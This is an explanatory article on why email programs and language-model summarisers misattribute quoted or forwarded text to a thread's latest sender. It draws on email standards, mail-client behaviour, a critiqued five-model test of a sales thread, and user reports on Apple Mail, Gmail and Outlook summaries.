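# Quoted and forwarded text in email threads misread as the latest sender's own words

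## How replies and forwards put one person's words in another person's message

Most email programs copy the earlier message into a reply, below the new text. After a few rounds, one person's message holds the words of three or four people. Someone forwarding a thread can add a single line to pages that others wrote. Human readers can usually tell who wrote what because the mail program sets the older words apart with a bar, an indent or a line such as "On Monday, Omar wrote:".

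Language models, the systems behind chat assistants and the automatic summaries in mail apps, work from the text, which may reach them without the bar or indent that marks a quotation. A model that summarises the thread can then attribute an old passage to the latest sender, the person in the From header of the newest message. For example, a colleague who only forwarded a cancellation can appear to have cancelled. Crediting a statement, decision or commitment to someone who did not make it is called misattribution. Internet standards and the help pages of mail programs provide good evidence of the formats that make it possible, but they contain no figures on how often models make the mistake, and those can only come from tests on actual summaries.

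In an invented example, Omar writes to Priya and Dana on Monday, "I have to cancel Thursday's review. I won't approve the budget before the audit." On Tuesday Priya replies to both of them, above his text, "Thanks. Could Dana use the room instead?" Her signature block, with her name, job title and phone extension, is between her question and the quoted copy of Omar's message. On Wednesday Dana forwards the whole thread to Lee, who received neither of the earlier emails, and adds, "See below. Works for me."

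Lee now has one email, from Dana. Omar wrote most of what matters in it.

### One name for the whole message

An email consists of a header, which holds fields such as From, To and Date, and a body, which holds the text. Resnick (2008), in *Internet Message Format*, the specification with the number RFC 5322, defines the From field as the author or authors of the message. A separate Sender field covers the case where one person transmits what another wrote. Resnick's example is a secretary who sends a message for someone else: the secretary's address goes in Sender and the actual author's in From. (The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which publishes these specifications, has since approved a revision as a full Internet Standard, according to IETF's *Protocol Action* notice.)

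The format distinguishes an author from a sender, but only for the message as a whole. The From field may list several addresses, but no field ties any of them to a particular paragraph. "From: Dana" correctly identifies the author of Wednesday's email, even though Dana wrote only five words of it.

AbdelRahman, Hassan and Bahgat (2010), in *A New Email Retrieval Ranking Approach*, observed that most email systems of the time treated the whole body as a single document, without separating the sender's own text from quotations. They searched for "Conference Call" using an email from the Enron corpus, a large public collection of mail from the failed energy company. Programs such as Gmail and Windows Mail ranked the email at the top of the results although it had nothing to do with the query, because the two words were scattered between the sender's text and the quotations. That search error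 is fairly harmless, but a summariser that makes the same assumption can attribute a decision to the wrong person.

### The marks between authors

Since the header cannot separate the authors, the body has to, through marks that mail programs insert.

The oldest quoting mark is the ">" at the start of a line. *The Text/Plain Format and DelSp Parameters* (RFC 3676; Gellens, 2004) specifies that in plain-text mail, a line beginning with ">" is quoted text, and the number of ">" characters is its quote depth. If everyone in the thread used plain text with these marks, Priya's words would reach Lee at depth one and Omar's at depth two. Depth counts how many times somebody has copied the text, but it doesn't identify who wrote it. If Omar had written again on Tuesday evening, his words would appear at two different depths in Dana's forward. Spacing also affects the count. Two marks side by side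 mean depth two, but if there is a space between them, the depth is one and the second ">" is part of the content.

Long lines damage the count. Each round of quoting adds a character, until some program breaks the line at its width limit and leaves the tail without its marks. Gellens calls this "embarrassing line wrap" and warns that it "often confuses attributions". In Omar's case it could look like this:

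```
>> I have to cancel Thursday's review. I won't approve the budget
> before the audit.
```

When the quoted line wrapped in Priya's reply, the end of it moved to a new line without a ">". Dana's program then added one ">" to every line, so the condition about the audit now has the same number of marks as Priya's own words and looks as if she wrote it. Gellens's remedy is a variant of plain text called Flowed, which uses a space at the end of a line to signal a soft break. The receiving program can then remove the marks, rewrap the paragraph and put the same number of marks back on each line. Flowed works only in programs that support it, and it doesn't help with formatted mail.

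RFC 3676 also describes the signature delimiter, a line of two hyphens and a space. Gellens treats it as a long-standing convention from Usenet, an older network of discussion groups. The delimiter lets programs find the signature and drop it from replies, according to an answer on the support forum of Mozilla, which is behind the Thunderbird mail program. But people find the hyphens ugly and turn them off. *How to fix two dashes above my signature*, a help page from the signature software company Exclaimer, points users to a Gmail tick box that both puts the signature before the quoted text and removes the "--" line above it. This produces the layout of Priya's reply, where her signature is directly above Omar's message with no delimiter to identify it as a signature.

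Warden (2008), in *How Gmail collapses quoted text*, a blog post about isolating the new text in a reply, lists three marks of quoted text: a row of dashes around "Original Message", an attribution line of the form "On [date], [name] wrote:", and a quoted header block with From, Sent, To and Subject lines. The dashes show only that older text follows. The attribution line and header block also identify who wrote it, but in ordinary text that anyone can edit. Repke and Krestel, in *Bringing Back Structure to Free Text Email Conversations with Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that quoted header blocks follow no standard format. Field names change with the language of the program, a value may run over several lines, and users trim or rewrite what they quote. A program that looks for fixed keywords may therefore miss where a block ends, even though a person can usually see it at a glance.

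Outlook relies heavily on the header block to separate the original message from the reply. According to Microsoft's *Change how the original message appears in replies and forwards*, Outlook includes the original text below the new message by default, but indents it or prefixes each line only if the user chooses that option. Even when the user chooses the prefix, according to the Outlook help site Slipstick, Outlook adds the ">" only to plain-text messages; in a reply to an HTML message, it draws a blue line beside the quoted text.

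Formatted email is written in HTML, the markup language of web pages, and a line of that kind comes from an element wrapped around the quoted text, usually with a border down its left side. Email programs use different elements for this. In GNOME's *Quoted text in HTML mails from Evolution displayed without "blue bar"* (2017), a mailing-list discussion about the Evolution mail program, participants compared Gmail's "blockquote" element, which had the class name "gmail_quote" and a thin grey border, with a "div" element distinguished only by its blue border. Evolution itself used a "blockquote" of the type "cite". Milan Crha, answering the bug report that followed at GNOME (2017), had always thought this was the standard way, but when he checked the HTML 4.01 and 5.1 specifications, he found it in neither. None of these three elements has a place for the author's name, though the posts are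 nine years old and the programs may well have changed since.

*Structured Quoted Content* (Tao, Gulbrandsen and Bucksch, July 2026) proposes a machine-readable format for quoted content in replies and forwards, to be sent alongside the ordinary visible quotation. It is an IETF draft, not a standard, and the format will help prevent misreading only in mail from programs that adopt it.

### Forwarding and attaching

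People use "forward" for several operations that handle authorship differently. In Resnick's account, the usual one makes the forwarded message the body of a new message, producing "an entirely new message from the forwarder". The original From field is no longer in the header, though the program may copy it into the body as text in a quoted header block.

RFC 5322 also describes resending, in which the program adds fields such as Resent-From but leaves the original header unchanged. The message then appears to come directly from its original sender. If Dana had resent Omar's email, Lee would have seen Omar's name in the From field.

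Outlook can also attach the original message, but this identifies the sender of that message only. The attachment is a complete message with its own header, so software that opens it can read Priya's name from the From field. When her email is attached on Wednesday, Omar's words are still quoted text inside it, because she put them there on Tuesday. Outlook also lets users leave the original out of a reply, but Microsoft notes that this option does not exist for forwards.

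### What the threading fields record

Mail programs use two further header fields, In-Reply-To and References, to group messages into conversations. These fields identify earlier messages but don't record who wrote each part of the text in the body. Each email should carry a unique Message-ID. When Priya replies to Omar, her program puts the ID of his message into In-Reply-To. It fills References with the contents of that field from Omar's message, if it had one, followed by the same ID. In a long thread, References therefore lists a chain of earlier messages.

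*Searching Personal Collections* (Bendersky, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) traces In-Reply-To back to 1975 and recounts that the early standard did not specify which values it could hold, so implementations diverged and developers had to reverse-engineer how other mail programs used it. Even if every program filled in these fields correctly, they would only link one whole message to another. Priya's In-Reply-To shows that her email answers Omar's, but not which lines of her email are his.

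Lee is worse off. A Message-ID doesn't contain the message's text and usually doesn't identify who wrote it. It is useful to someone who has the message it refers to, but Lee has only Dana's forward. AbdelRahman and colleagues list joining a conversation late, or receiving a forward after a series of replies, among the ordinary cases that an email system must handle. Software can recover some of the reply order from the quoted text, but it needs the marks in the body to do so.

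### The thread before and after flattening

On Lee's screen, Dana's email looks roughly like this. The vertical bar stands for the border of the HTML container.

```
From: Dana
To: Lee
Subject: FW: Thursday's review

See below. Works for me.

From: Priya
Sent: Tuesday 10:12
To: Omar; Dana
Subject: RE: Thursday's review

Thanks. Could Dana use the room instead?

Priya
Office Manager, ext. 4410

On Monday, Omar wrote:
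| I have to cancel Thursday's review.
| I won't approve the budget before the audit.
```

Before a model summarises a formatted message, software often flattens it into plain text. In the source code of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, a cleaning function passes the email body to an HTML parser and uses get_text() to keep the words without the tags. The LangChain tool that fetches a message from Gmail uses this function and returns a thread ID, a short snippet, the body, the subject and one sender per message. This code isn't evidence of how the summarisers inside Gmail, Outlook or Apple Mail work, and their makers may prepare the text quite differently.

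Flattened all the way to a single run of text, with the sender in a field of its own, the email becomes:

```
Sender: Dana
Body: See below. Works for me. From: Priya Sent: Tuesday 10:12 To: Omar;
Dana Subject: RE: Thursday's review Thanks. Could Dana use the room
instead? Priya Office Manager, ext. 4410 On Monday, Omar wrote: I have to
cancel Thursday's review. I won't approve the budget before the audit.
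```

A correct summary would say, "Omar cancelled Thursday's review and will not approve the budget before the audit. Priya asked whether Dana could use the room instead. Dana forwarded the exchange and wrote that it works for her, probably meaning the room." An incorrect summary would say, "Dana cancelled the review and refused the budget."

The marks did not all vanish in the flattening. Some had gone days earlier.

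| Step | Mark lost | What still identifies the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Priya replies on Tuesday | Omar's From header | The attribution line and the bar beside his words |
| Gmail's signature setting applies to her reply | The "-- " line above her signature | Line breaks around the signature |
| Dana forwards on Wednesday | Priya's From header | The quoted header block |
| Software flattens the email | The bar and the line breaks | The words "From: Priya" and "Omar wrote:" |

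After the last step, a careful reader can still tell that Omar wrote the cancellation, because "Omar wrote:" comes immediately before it. A model that summarizes this text wrongly has missed that evidence. However, Dana's name is more prominent, because it appears in a labelled field at the top, while Omar's is in the middle of a paragraph, after a phone extension.

The wrong summary also changes what Omar decided. He would not approve the budget before the audit, which is a postponement, but "refused the budget" leaves out that condition. Lee has no earlier email to check the summary against and would probably write to Dana to ask why.

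### When the signature becomes a label

The attribution line is only text, so it can be lost. Priya might delete it while tidying her reply, or a script that removes header-like lines might take it out. The flattened email would then end with "Could Dana use the room instead? Priya Office Manager, ext. 4410 I have to cancel Thursday's review."

The natural misreading here is that Priya cancelled the review. An attribution line or quoted header block puts the writer's name before their words, while a signature puts it after them. Once the line breaks and the "-- " are gone, a bare name between two passages could belong to either one, and a name and job title followed by a first-person sentence look a lot like a speaker label in a transcript. Without "Omar wrote:", Omar's name appears only among the addressees on Priya's "To" line. A reader could guess that he cancelled the review, because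 Priya's "Thanks" must be a reply to somebody, but the honest summary would be that an earlier participant cancelled it.

Repke and Krestel print a real Enron email that shows this ambiguity. The newest message reads "Thank you for your help." Below it are the line "ISC Hotline", a date and time, and "Sent by: Randi Howard". They label "ISC Hotline" a signature, which would make it part of the thank-you message. It could just as well be the start of the quoted header, since the date comes right after it and the message underneath did come from the hotline, with Howard's name at the bottom. If researchers annotating by hand can reasonably disagree about such a line, a model working from flattened text has no better basis for labeling it with certainty. One example cannot show how common the pattern is.

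### What "Works for me" approves

Dana's own words are hard to summarise even with every mark in place, because "Works for me" could refer to several things. Priya's question mentions Dana by name and asks for this kind of answer, so Dana is probably replying to it and taking the room. She could also mean that the cancellation suits her or, less plausibly, that she agrees with Omar that the budget should wait for the audit.

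If she does mean that, she is endorsing Omar's decision rather than making it. Nothing in the thread suggests that Dana has any authority over the budget. Reporting that "Dana agreed" at least avoids attributing Omar's decision to her, but the reader still needs to know what she agreed to. If the thread doesn't make that clear, quoting her three words is safer than interpreting them.

### Inline replies

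So far the new text has always sat on top of the old, the arrangement known as top-posting. Some people answer point by point instead, between the lines they are answering. If Priya had done so in plain text, her email would have read:

```
On Monday, Omar wrote:
> I have to cancel Thursday's review.
Thanks. Could Dana use the room instead?
> I won't approve the budget before the audit.
```

In HTML mail, bars would replace the ">" marks, and flattening would remove the bars, leaving: "On Monday, Omar wrote: I have to cancel Thursday's review. Thanks. Could Dana use the room instead? I won't approve the budget before the audit." The attribution line survives, but it now appears to cover all four sentences, including Priya's question. A reader who notices that someone else is speaking from "Thanks" onwards can't tell where that person stops, and may think Priya is the one refusing to approve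 the budget. This reply has three boundaries, counting the one after the attribution line, whereas a top-posted reply has one. The ">" was the only mark on two of the three.

Outlook partly solves this problem. Microsoft's *Reply with inline comments within the original message text* describes a setting that puts text the user chooses, such as a name, in brackets before each comment. The label in "[Priya] Thanks. Could Dana use the room instead?" would survive flattening because it consists of ordinary characters. But it marks only where her comment starts, so the sentence about the budget would still follow directly under her name.

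## A 31-message sales thread given to five models in March 2026

An article on HackerNoon, a site for technology posts by outside contributors, describes a test of five models on a real email thread. Its author works at iGPT, which sells software that prepares email for a model to read. That software produced the better-scoring input in the second half of the test. The author discloses this and calls the percentages "directional, not definitive". They come from a single thread, so they are weak evidence of how often models misattribute quoted text. The individual mistakes are more useful, because the author describes several of them in enough detail for a reader to check.

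The thread is a negotiation between a software vendor and a prospective customer, with the names changed. Eight people wrote 31 messages over three weeks. The subject line changes partway through, a new participant joins at message 12, and people reply to different earlier messages, so the conversation splits into side discussions. At message 7, somebody accidentally forwards the vendor's internal pricing discussion to the customer. The author chose this thread because it had all these complications, so it is a hard case, not a random sample.

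In March 2026 the author gave the raw thread, about 47,000 tokens (word fragments) long, to five models: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Grok 4.20 Beta from xAI, and Mistral Large 3. The author used the same prompt to ask each model for current decisions, open tasks with owners, deadlines, changes during the thread, and risks or contradictions. None could use tools or search the web. Two people scored the answers by hand, with partial credit, against an answer key from someone who knew the whole deal and was not the author. The author does not report whether the scorers worked for iGPT, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which input an answer came from.

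### Words credited to the wrong person or message

The most relevant mistake concerns a custom integration that the vendor considered building. In message 9 James, the vendor's account executive, told colleagues that the client was open to it if the vendor could deliver in time. People discussed it for four messages, then moved on to pricing without rejecting it. In message 21 David Kim, the customer's head of engineering, wrote about scheduling. His mail program included the earlier thread below his reply, including James's sentence. Mistral Large 3 listed the integration as an "active agreed item" and cited message 21 as the source.

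David had not agreed to this. But anyone who follows the citation will find an email from him that mentions the integration, and could easily conclude that he had confirmed it. David was not the latest sender, since ten more messages followed his, and the model seems to have named a message rather than a person. It is still the same confusion between repeated and new words.

It is unclear how David could quote message 9 if James wrote it to his own team. The only leak the author mentions is the forward at message 7, which came too early to include it. James may have copied the customer in, or there may have been a second leak.

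The leaked discussion at message 7 included approval of a 15% discount. By message 13 the vendor's finance team had cut the discount to 12%, and in message 19 the customer asked for "current" pricing. GPT-5.4 reported the 15% discount as the agreed price. The author presents this as GPT-5.4's most revealing failure, but according to the answer tables, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3 gave the same figure.

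This error is at least as much about time as about authorship. A model could correctly identify who approved the 15% and still miss the revision, or get the date right and miss that the approval came from an internal discussion among the vendor's staff.

The third case is plain misattribution. In message 18 Priya, the vendor's solution architect (not the Priya in the invented thread), wrote, "I'll send the POC scope document by Friday." A POC, or proof of concept, is a trial of the product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 credited the promise to James, who had written the most messages, and the tables show that GPT-5.4 did too. Quoting may have played no part in the error, since Priya's sentence was new text in her own message, even if later replies repeated it.

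The article opens with a task that a model assigned to the wrong person because the relevant sentence appeared only in quoted history. By message 21, according to the article, mail programs had copied that sentence 12 times. It could be James's sentence from message 9, which the next 12 messages could have repeated, but not Priya's from message 18, which only three could have repeated by then. The opening seems to combine two different errors.

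| Model | Discount reported | Credited Priya's promise to James | Listed the dropped integration as agreed | Commitments invented from quoted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | Yes | No | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15% | No | Yes | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 12% | No | No | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15% | No | Yes | 1 |

The last column totals five invented commitments, four of which probably come from the same integration. GPT-5.4, Mistral and Gemini each listed it as an agreement, and Gemini also invented a task to follow it up. The source of Grok's invented commitment is unclear, because every agreement and task in its rows of the tables is real.

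The author also offers a second explanation for the integration error, which is that nobody explicitly closed a long discussion. Models could make that mistake in a thread with no quoted text. Only Mistral's citation of message 21 links the error to quoted text, and a model's citations do not reliably show what led to its answer. A model can also misattribute a promise without inventing anything from quoted text, as Sonnet did when it attributed Priya's promise to James.

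### Errors that quoting does not explain

Gemini's best-documented mistake came from a fork in the thread. David replied to message 14 and agreed to a 30-day proof of concept (POC). Lisa Park, from the customer's procurement department, replied to message 11 and wanted the POC to wait for a compliance review. Gemini reported that "the team agreed to a 30-day POC pending compliance review", a compromise that nobody had proposed. The author blames the loss of the header fields that record which message each email answers.

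Restoring that information may not be enough. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models complete discussions from Hacker News, Reddit and Stack Exchange, including the reply links, and asked four-option questions about them. The models averaged 43.9%, against 72.4% for human readers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, both in the iGPT test, scored close to the average. Questions that compared different branches were the hardest, at 38.6%. Many of the questions ask for interpretation and are harder than finding out who promised a document, but the results show that models can misread a fork even when they are given its structure.

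Other mistakes have even less to do with who wrote what. Grok made up details about a competitor that the customer had only mentioned. Three models missed that Rachel Torres, the customer's CFO, had left two direct questions about price unanswered. Several wrongly named James as a decision-maker, which a model could do even after attributing every sentence in the thread correctly. Some of these errors count towards the scores below, so only the owner attribution score comes close to measuring misattribution, and it doesn't separate quoted text from new text.

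### Checking the scores

For the second half of the test, the author ran the thread through iGPT's product and gave the output to the same five models with the same questions. The averages rose on every measure.

| Measure | Raw email | Structured input | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | about 42% | about 91% | 49 |
| Owner attribution | about 48% | about 94% | 46 |
| Deadline extraction | about 56% | about 89% | 33 |
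| Resistance to outdated history | about 35% | about 88% | 53 |
| Branch awareness | about 30% | about 85% | 55 |
| Contradiction detection | about 38% | about 82% | 44 |

The author then gives the average composite gain as 29 points. No weighted average of these six rows can be that low, because the smallest gain among them is 33. Their simple mean is just under 47. The composite could include measures missing from the table, but it would take nearly four more of equal weight, with no improvement, to bring the mean down to 29. The author compares the 29 with the spread of about 8 points among the five models on raw email to support the article's main claim, that changing the input matters more than three times as much as changing the model.

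The author also miscounts the models that listed James as a decision-maker, giving four of the five when the table shows three (GPT-5.4, Gemini and Mistral). The error probably comes from an earlier sentence, which correctly states that four models misidentified decision-makers. Sonnet was the fourth, but its mistake involved Lisa. The author also writes that most models missed Rachel or could not determine her role, though four of the five named her.

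The owner attribution score matters most here and is the hardest to reproduce. The answer key has four tasks, so the five models had 20 chances to name the right owner. If a missing task counts as wrong, the article's table shows three correct answers for GPT-5.4, two for Sonnet, four for Gemini, three for Grok and three for Mistral. That is 15 out of 20, or 75%, but the article reports about 48%. The scorers may have deducted points for Gemini's invented task or included other questions, but the article has no scoring rule to confirm this. If 75% is closer to the truth, the gain from structured input shrinks from 46 points to 19. The article doesn't include the structured answers, so readers can't recount that score.

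### How much the thread should have grown

The author puts the unique text at about 11,000 tokens, so the raw thread was 4.3 times as long. He or she attributes the extra length to mail programs that quote the full history in every reply, but a short calculation shows that they can't all have done so.

Suppose a thread has n messages of equal length and each reply quotes every earlier message. The first message contains one unit of text, the second contains two, and the last contains n, so the total is 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2. Only n of those units are unique, so quoting multiplies the text by (n + 1)/2. For 31 messages that factor is 16, and 11,000 unique tokens would have become about 176,000.

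At 4.3, the average message carried its own text and a little over three messages' worth of repeats. Several things could account for the gap:

- Branches reduce the copying, because a reply quotes only the messages on its own line of descent. They don't reduce it enough. A trunk of ten messages that splits into three branches of seven would still grow about 11 times.
- Some people delete old text before replying, or start a fresh email. The change of subject line could mark such a break.
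- Messages differ in length. With full quoting, the first message appears 31 times and the last only once, so long late messages lower the factor. For this alone to explain 4.3, the average word would have to come from around message 28.
- The 11,000 tokens may include text that is not new writing, such as the forwarded discussion or signature blocks that the cleaning missed.

Trimmed quotations combined with branching seem the most likely explanation. Headers and formatting code can't explain it, since they would make the raw text longer.

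The author also writes that the twentieth message contains 19 copies of the first, but in a fully quoted chain it contains only one. The 19 copies are spread over the 19 replies. Kennard counts copies across the whole thread in *Context Engineering Has a Blind Spot*, another iGPT post, and writes that the same text can appear up to 20 times in a thread with 20 replies.

Another vendor's figure is also lower than the formula would give. Nylas, which sells email APIs, says a typical 12-message thread is about 8,000 tokens before cleaning and 2,500 after. That is a 3.2-fold difference, compared with 6.5-fold if every message quoted all the earlier ones. Nylas's cleaning also removes signatures, so quotation alone accounts for even less. Neither company explains how it measured its figure, but both figures suggest that real threads contain much less repeated text than the worst case.

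### What else changed with the input

Even if every score were right, the comparison could not show that quoted text caused the errors. iGPT's product removed the duplicates, but it also rebuilt the thread, put the messages in order, and added who wrote each one, when, and in reply to whom. The input presumably became much shorter as well. Any of these changes could have helped Sonnet attribute Priya's promise to her.

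Some of these changes may matter less than others. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the comments in their discussions, the average score fell by only 3.5 points, and longer discussions were only slightly harder than shorter ones. But forum comments contain far less repeated text than email threads, so these results may not hold for email.

A more serious problem is that the structured input may have contained the answers. It recorded "what changed between messages", and the models had to say what had changed during the thread. According to the methods note, the input came from iGPT's service. The author's sample code queries that service for decisions and task owners, and the service returns a list of decisions, tasks with owners, deadlines and risks. If the five models received a list like that, they were copying another system's answers. Elsewhere the author describes the input as a clean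 thread with an author for each message, which would be a much fairer test. A reader can't tell which input the models received without seeing it.

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. The simplest would use four versions of the same thread, with and without quoted text and with and without an author label on each message, and run each version several times. If removing only the quoted text fixed Mistral's error, repetition would be a likely cause.

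### Why models might make the error

The author proposes three mechanisms that bear on authorship. All three are plausible, and the test examines none of them.

The first is repetition. An old statement that appears a dozen times may outweigh a correction that appears twice. This is consistent with the discount result, where three of the five models chose 15% over the later 12%. But the author also offers another reason, that "approved at 15%" sounds more settled than "we're revising to 12%". The author mentions attention weights, which govern how much each token affects the others inside a model, but reports no measurements of them.

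Models can also report superseded decisions when nobody quotes anything. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that store and retrieve facts from long workplace chats among many people. The best system scored 27.1% on questions about decisions that had since changed, such as a rescheduled deadline. The score is low partly because Yang and colleagues generated the chats artificially and kept only questions that a simple search-based system had failed.

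The evidence is better for **lost headers**, though it doesn't come from email. In *Voices as Handles*, Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026) mixed sessions in which different people told one assistant different things about the same topics, such as their hobbies. They then asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, what a particular person had said. It answered 71.88% of the questions correctly with correct speaker labels, but only 24.21% without labels, which is no better than guessing.

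Wrong labels reduced accuracy more than missing ones. In another version of the test, Xu and colleagues replaced the written labels with codes derived from each speaker's voice, which worked almost as well. When they paired the relevant statements with other people's codes, accuracy fell to 2.95%, apparently because the model followed the false code. Similarly, James's quoted sentence appears under a From header with David's name.

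Xu and colleagues removed the clues that would reveal who was speaking. On questions about meetings from an existing collection, the same model scored 84.39% with speaker labels and 81.76% without them. The sales thread presumably had greetings, signatures and job roles as clues, so the effect of losing headers there could be anywhere between these extremes. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of meeting transcription, likewise notes that a summarising model can compensate for some wrong speaker labels.

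It is unclear whether the headers were missing, because the author writes in one place that threading noise had buried them and in another that flattening strips them out. If "From: Priya" was still above message 18, something other than a missing header caused the error.

That leaves the **ambiguous "I"**. *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* (2026) points out that the same person can be "I" in one email and "you" in the next. In *CEREC*, a collection of 6,001 Enron threads, Dakle and Moldovan (2021) tried a baseline rule that "I" is the sender and "you" is the recipient. This rule would have correctly attributed Priya's promise to her. But it would fail on quoted text if a program took the sender from the outer message, because James's "I" inside David's email would be read as David.

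Dakle and Moldovan also tested whether marking the parts of an email helped an older language model work out which words refer to the same person or thing. Labeling the header, body and footer raised its score from 55.57 to 56.53, while marking where each message began and ended lowered it to 54.40. With only 20 test threads, such small differences could easily be chance, but they don't support the idea that marking message boundaries alone solves the problem.

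An ambiguous "I" also doesn't explain why the promise was attributed to James in particular. The author thinks Sonnet fell back on the name that occurred most often. It may instead have chosen James because an account executive was the natural person to send a document to a customer. *PersonaEval* (2025) suggests another shortcut, based on case studies of dialogue with the speakers' names hidden, in which models guess from speaking style and overlook explicit clues such as one character addressing another by name. Swapping the names of Priya and James, or giving James fewer messages, would help to separate these possibilities. Three of the five models attributed the promise correctly from the same text.

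### No independent repeat

Nobody appears to have repeated the iGPT test independently or published a controlled experiment that varies author labels on quoted email. The author predicts that newer models will show the same pattern, but no result published by October 2026 confirms or refutes this.

Newer email tests do not measure whether models attribute quoted text to the right writer. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gave eight model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 206 tasks such as filing messages and arranging meetings. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5%. A model can fail such a task for many reasons, and none of the 16 task categories is about who wrote a quoted passage. *Lost in the Request* (2026) varies how users word their requests to an email assistant and finds that indirect requests cause the most trouble. Its results do not show whether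 models misread quotations in the emails.

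## Summaries in Apple Mail, Gmail and Outlook

The scorers in the iGPT test had an answer key, but people who read summaries in their own mail program can check them only against the thread. Their published complaints are scattered anecdotes, many about Apple's beta software from 2024, and none shows a summary crediting quoted text to the latest sender. The companies' help pages are good evidence of what each program summarises and what it offers as a source, but they give no error rates.

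### Reports from Apple Mail users

Cabel Sasser, co-founder of the software company Panic, described a thread that could easily lead to this mistake. In August 2024 he was using a beta of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, when his father forwarded him a phishing email and asked whether it was legitimate. Sasser replied, "Definitely not!" His father wrote back, "I got suspicious," and Sasser posted an image of Apple's summary of that reply. *Beta for Apple Intelligence in Apple Mail* (2024), a blog post that collects users' reactions, quotes Sasser's text but omits the image.

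If both men's programs quoted earlier text in the usual way, the father's last email contained three new words, along with the quoted text of Sasser's answer and the scammer's message. But without the wording of the summary, the case is not evidence for or against misattribution. Sasser called the episode "hilarious", which would fit many kinds of mistake.

The same post includes a complaint from another user, Ezekiel Elin, that Apple Intelligence "keeps flipping the direction of payments" in receipts from Venmo, a payment app. Such a summary names the right two people but swaps the payer and the recipient. Quoted text is an unlikely cause, because a receipt is normally new text from a single sender.

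Another mistake about who said what appears in *Is Apple Intelligence summarization in Mail on the Mac working for others?* (2024), a discussion Adam Engst started on the forum of the Mac publication TidBITS. One participant found the summaries of the forum's notification emails accurate, except that they sometimes contained "users think" when only one user had expressed the opinion.

Apple Mail summarised the discussion for one participant and correctly reported that some people had the feature working while Engst still could not use it in Mail, Safari or Notes. The participant doesn't say whether Mail summarised several messages, each with its own header, or one email containing several people's posts. Only the single email would have tested whether Mail could tell authors apart within a message.

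These reports are about two years old, and Apple may have fixed the problems since. A post on Apple's support forum, *Is there a way to turn off the AI summary in Mail* (2025), still complains that the summaries "are wrong", but gives no example.

### A signature that apparently changed the language

The helpdesk product Thread writes a title-length summary for each email conversation. Westra reports in *Thread AI Summary Changed to Wrong Language* that on 20 March 2026 it replaced the English title "FW: M365 Quarantined Emails" with the Spanish "Consulta sobre seguridad de enlace recibido en correo" ("Query about the safety of a link received by email"). The only Spanish in the conversation was "Hablo Español" ("I speak Spanish") in the sender's signature block.

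Westra concluded that the phrase had determined the language of the whole summary. This is plausible, but it is one customer's inference, and no reply from the company appears under the report. A language setting elsewhere in the product could have had the same effect. Thread could check by deleting the phrase and running the summary again.

If Westra is right, the software treated a signature as part of the message's content. It didn't credit anyone's words to the wrong person, and the Spanish title seems to describe the query reasonably well. The report is still relevant because signatures often separate new text from quoted text.

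### Why a wrong speaker may go unreported

Limited searches of news coverage, support forums and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, found no documented case of Apple Mail, Gmail or Outlook attributing quoted words to the latest sender. The closest match, the database's entry *Apple Intelligence Allegedly Flags Scam Messages as High Priority*, collects five press reports about Apple's software prioritizing phishing emails and rewording scams so that they looked more legitimate, but neither problem involves misattributed words. Sasser had complained about the prioritized phishing emails two weeks before his father's email.

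A shortage of users can't explain the lack of reports. Google made Gmail's conversation summaries free for all users in January 2026, according to ITPro's *Google is overhauling Gmail with new Gemini AI features*. In November it began turning them on by default for every adult on Workspace, its paid service for organisations, as Alamo reports in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (2026). Microsoft had already extended Outlook's Summarize button to people without a paid Copilot licence, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Summarize Email Thread Feature Coming to Outlook* (2025).

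The makers may have solved the problem, or the error may be rare. It is also unusually hard to notice. Any English reader would find a Spanish title odd, but "Dana cancelled the review" looks normal because Dana is in the thread and somebody did cancel. To find the mistake, Lee would have to open the email and read past Dana's own words, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

The errors people notice often contradict information outside the email. HRExaminer's *AI Is Very Easy to Trust* describes a wrong delivery date in a Google summary, which the writer caught only after recovering a forgotten password and looking up the order. Lee has no similar page to check who cancelled a meeting. Omar and Dana would both recognise the error at once, but only Lee sees the summary.

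An inaccurate summary may mislead even people who have read the original thread. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno in which people watched a short video and then read a summary of it. When the summary got a detail wrong, their memory of the video shifted towards the error. Nobody has shown the same effect for email threads, where readers can go back and check the messages.

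Even a reader who notices that a summary attributes words to the wrong person has little reason to report it publicly. Gmail's "Bad suggestion" button sends the complaint to Google. A convincing public report would have to include the thread, and work threads are often confidential. The lack of public reports is therefore only weak evidence that the error is rare, though it doesn't suggest that the error is common either.

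### What each program summarises

The help pages for Apple Mail, Gmail and Outlook differ in what they describe a single summary as covering. Apple's page dates from May 2026. Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* dates from August 2026, and Microsoft's *Summarize an email thread with Copilot in Outlook* from December 2025. Later versions of the programs may work differently.

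| Program | What it summarises | What the reader can use to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Mail | Each unread email in the inbox, and a single email or whole thread on request | The emails themselves; no citations described |
| Gmail | The key points and replies of a thread | The emails themselves; no citations described |
| Outlook | The thread, with about one sentence for each message | Numbered citations to emails, though not necessarily in every summary |

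In Apple Mail, the inbox summary replaces an older preview that shows the first lines of the most recent message. Users can return to that preview by turning summaries off. In a top-posted reply, those first lines are the latest sender's own words. Lee would see "See below. Works for me.", which is unhelpful but contains only Dana's own words. To be more useful, a summary has to draw on the older text and distinguish what each person wrote.

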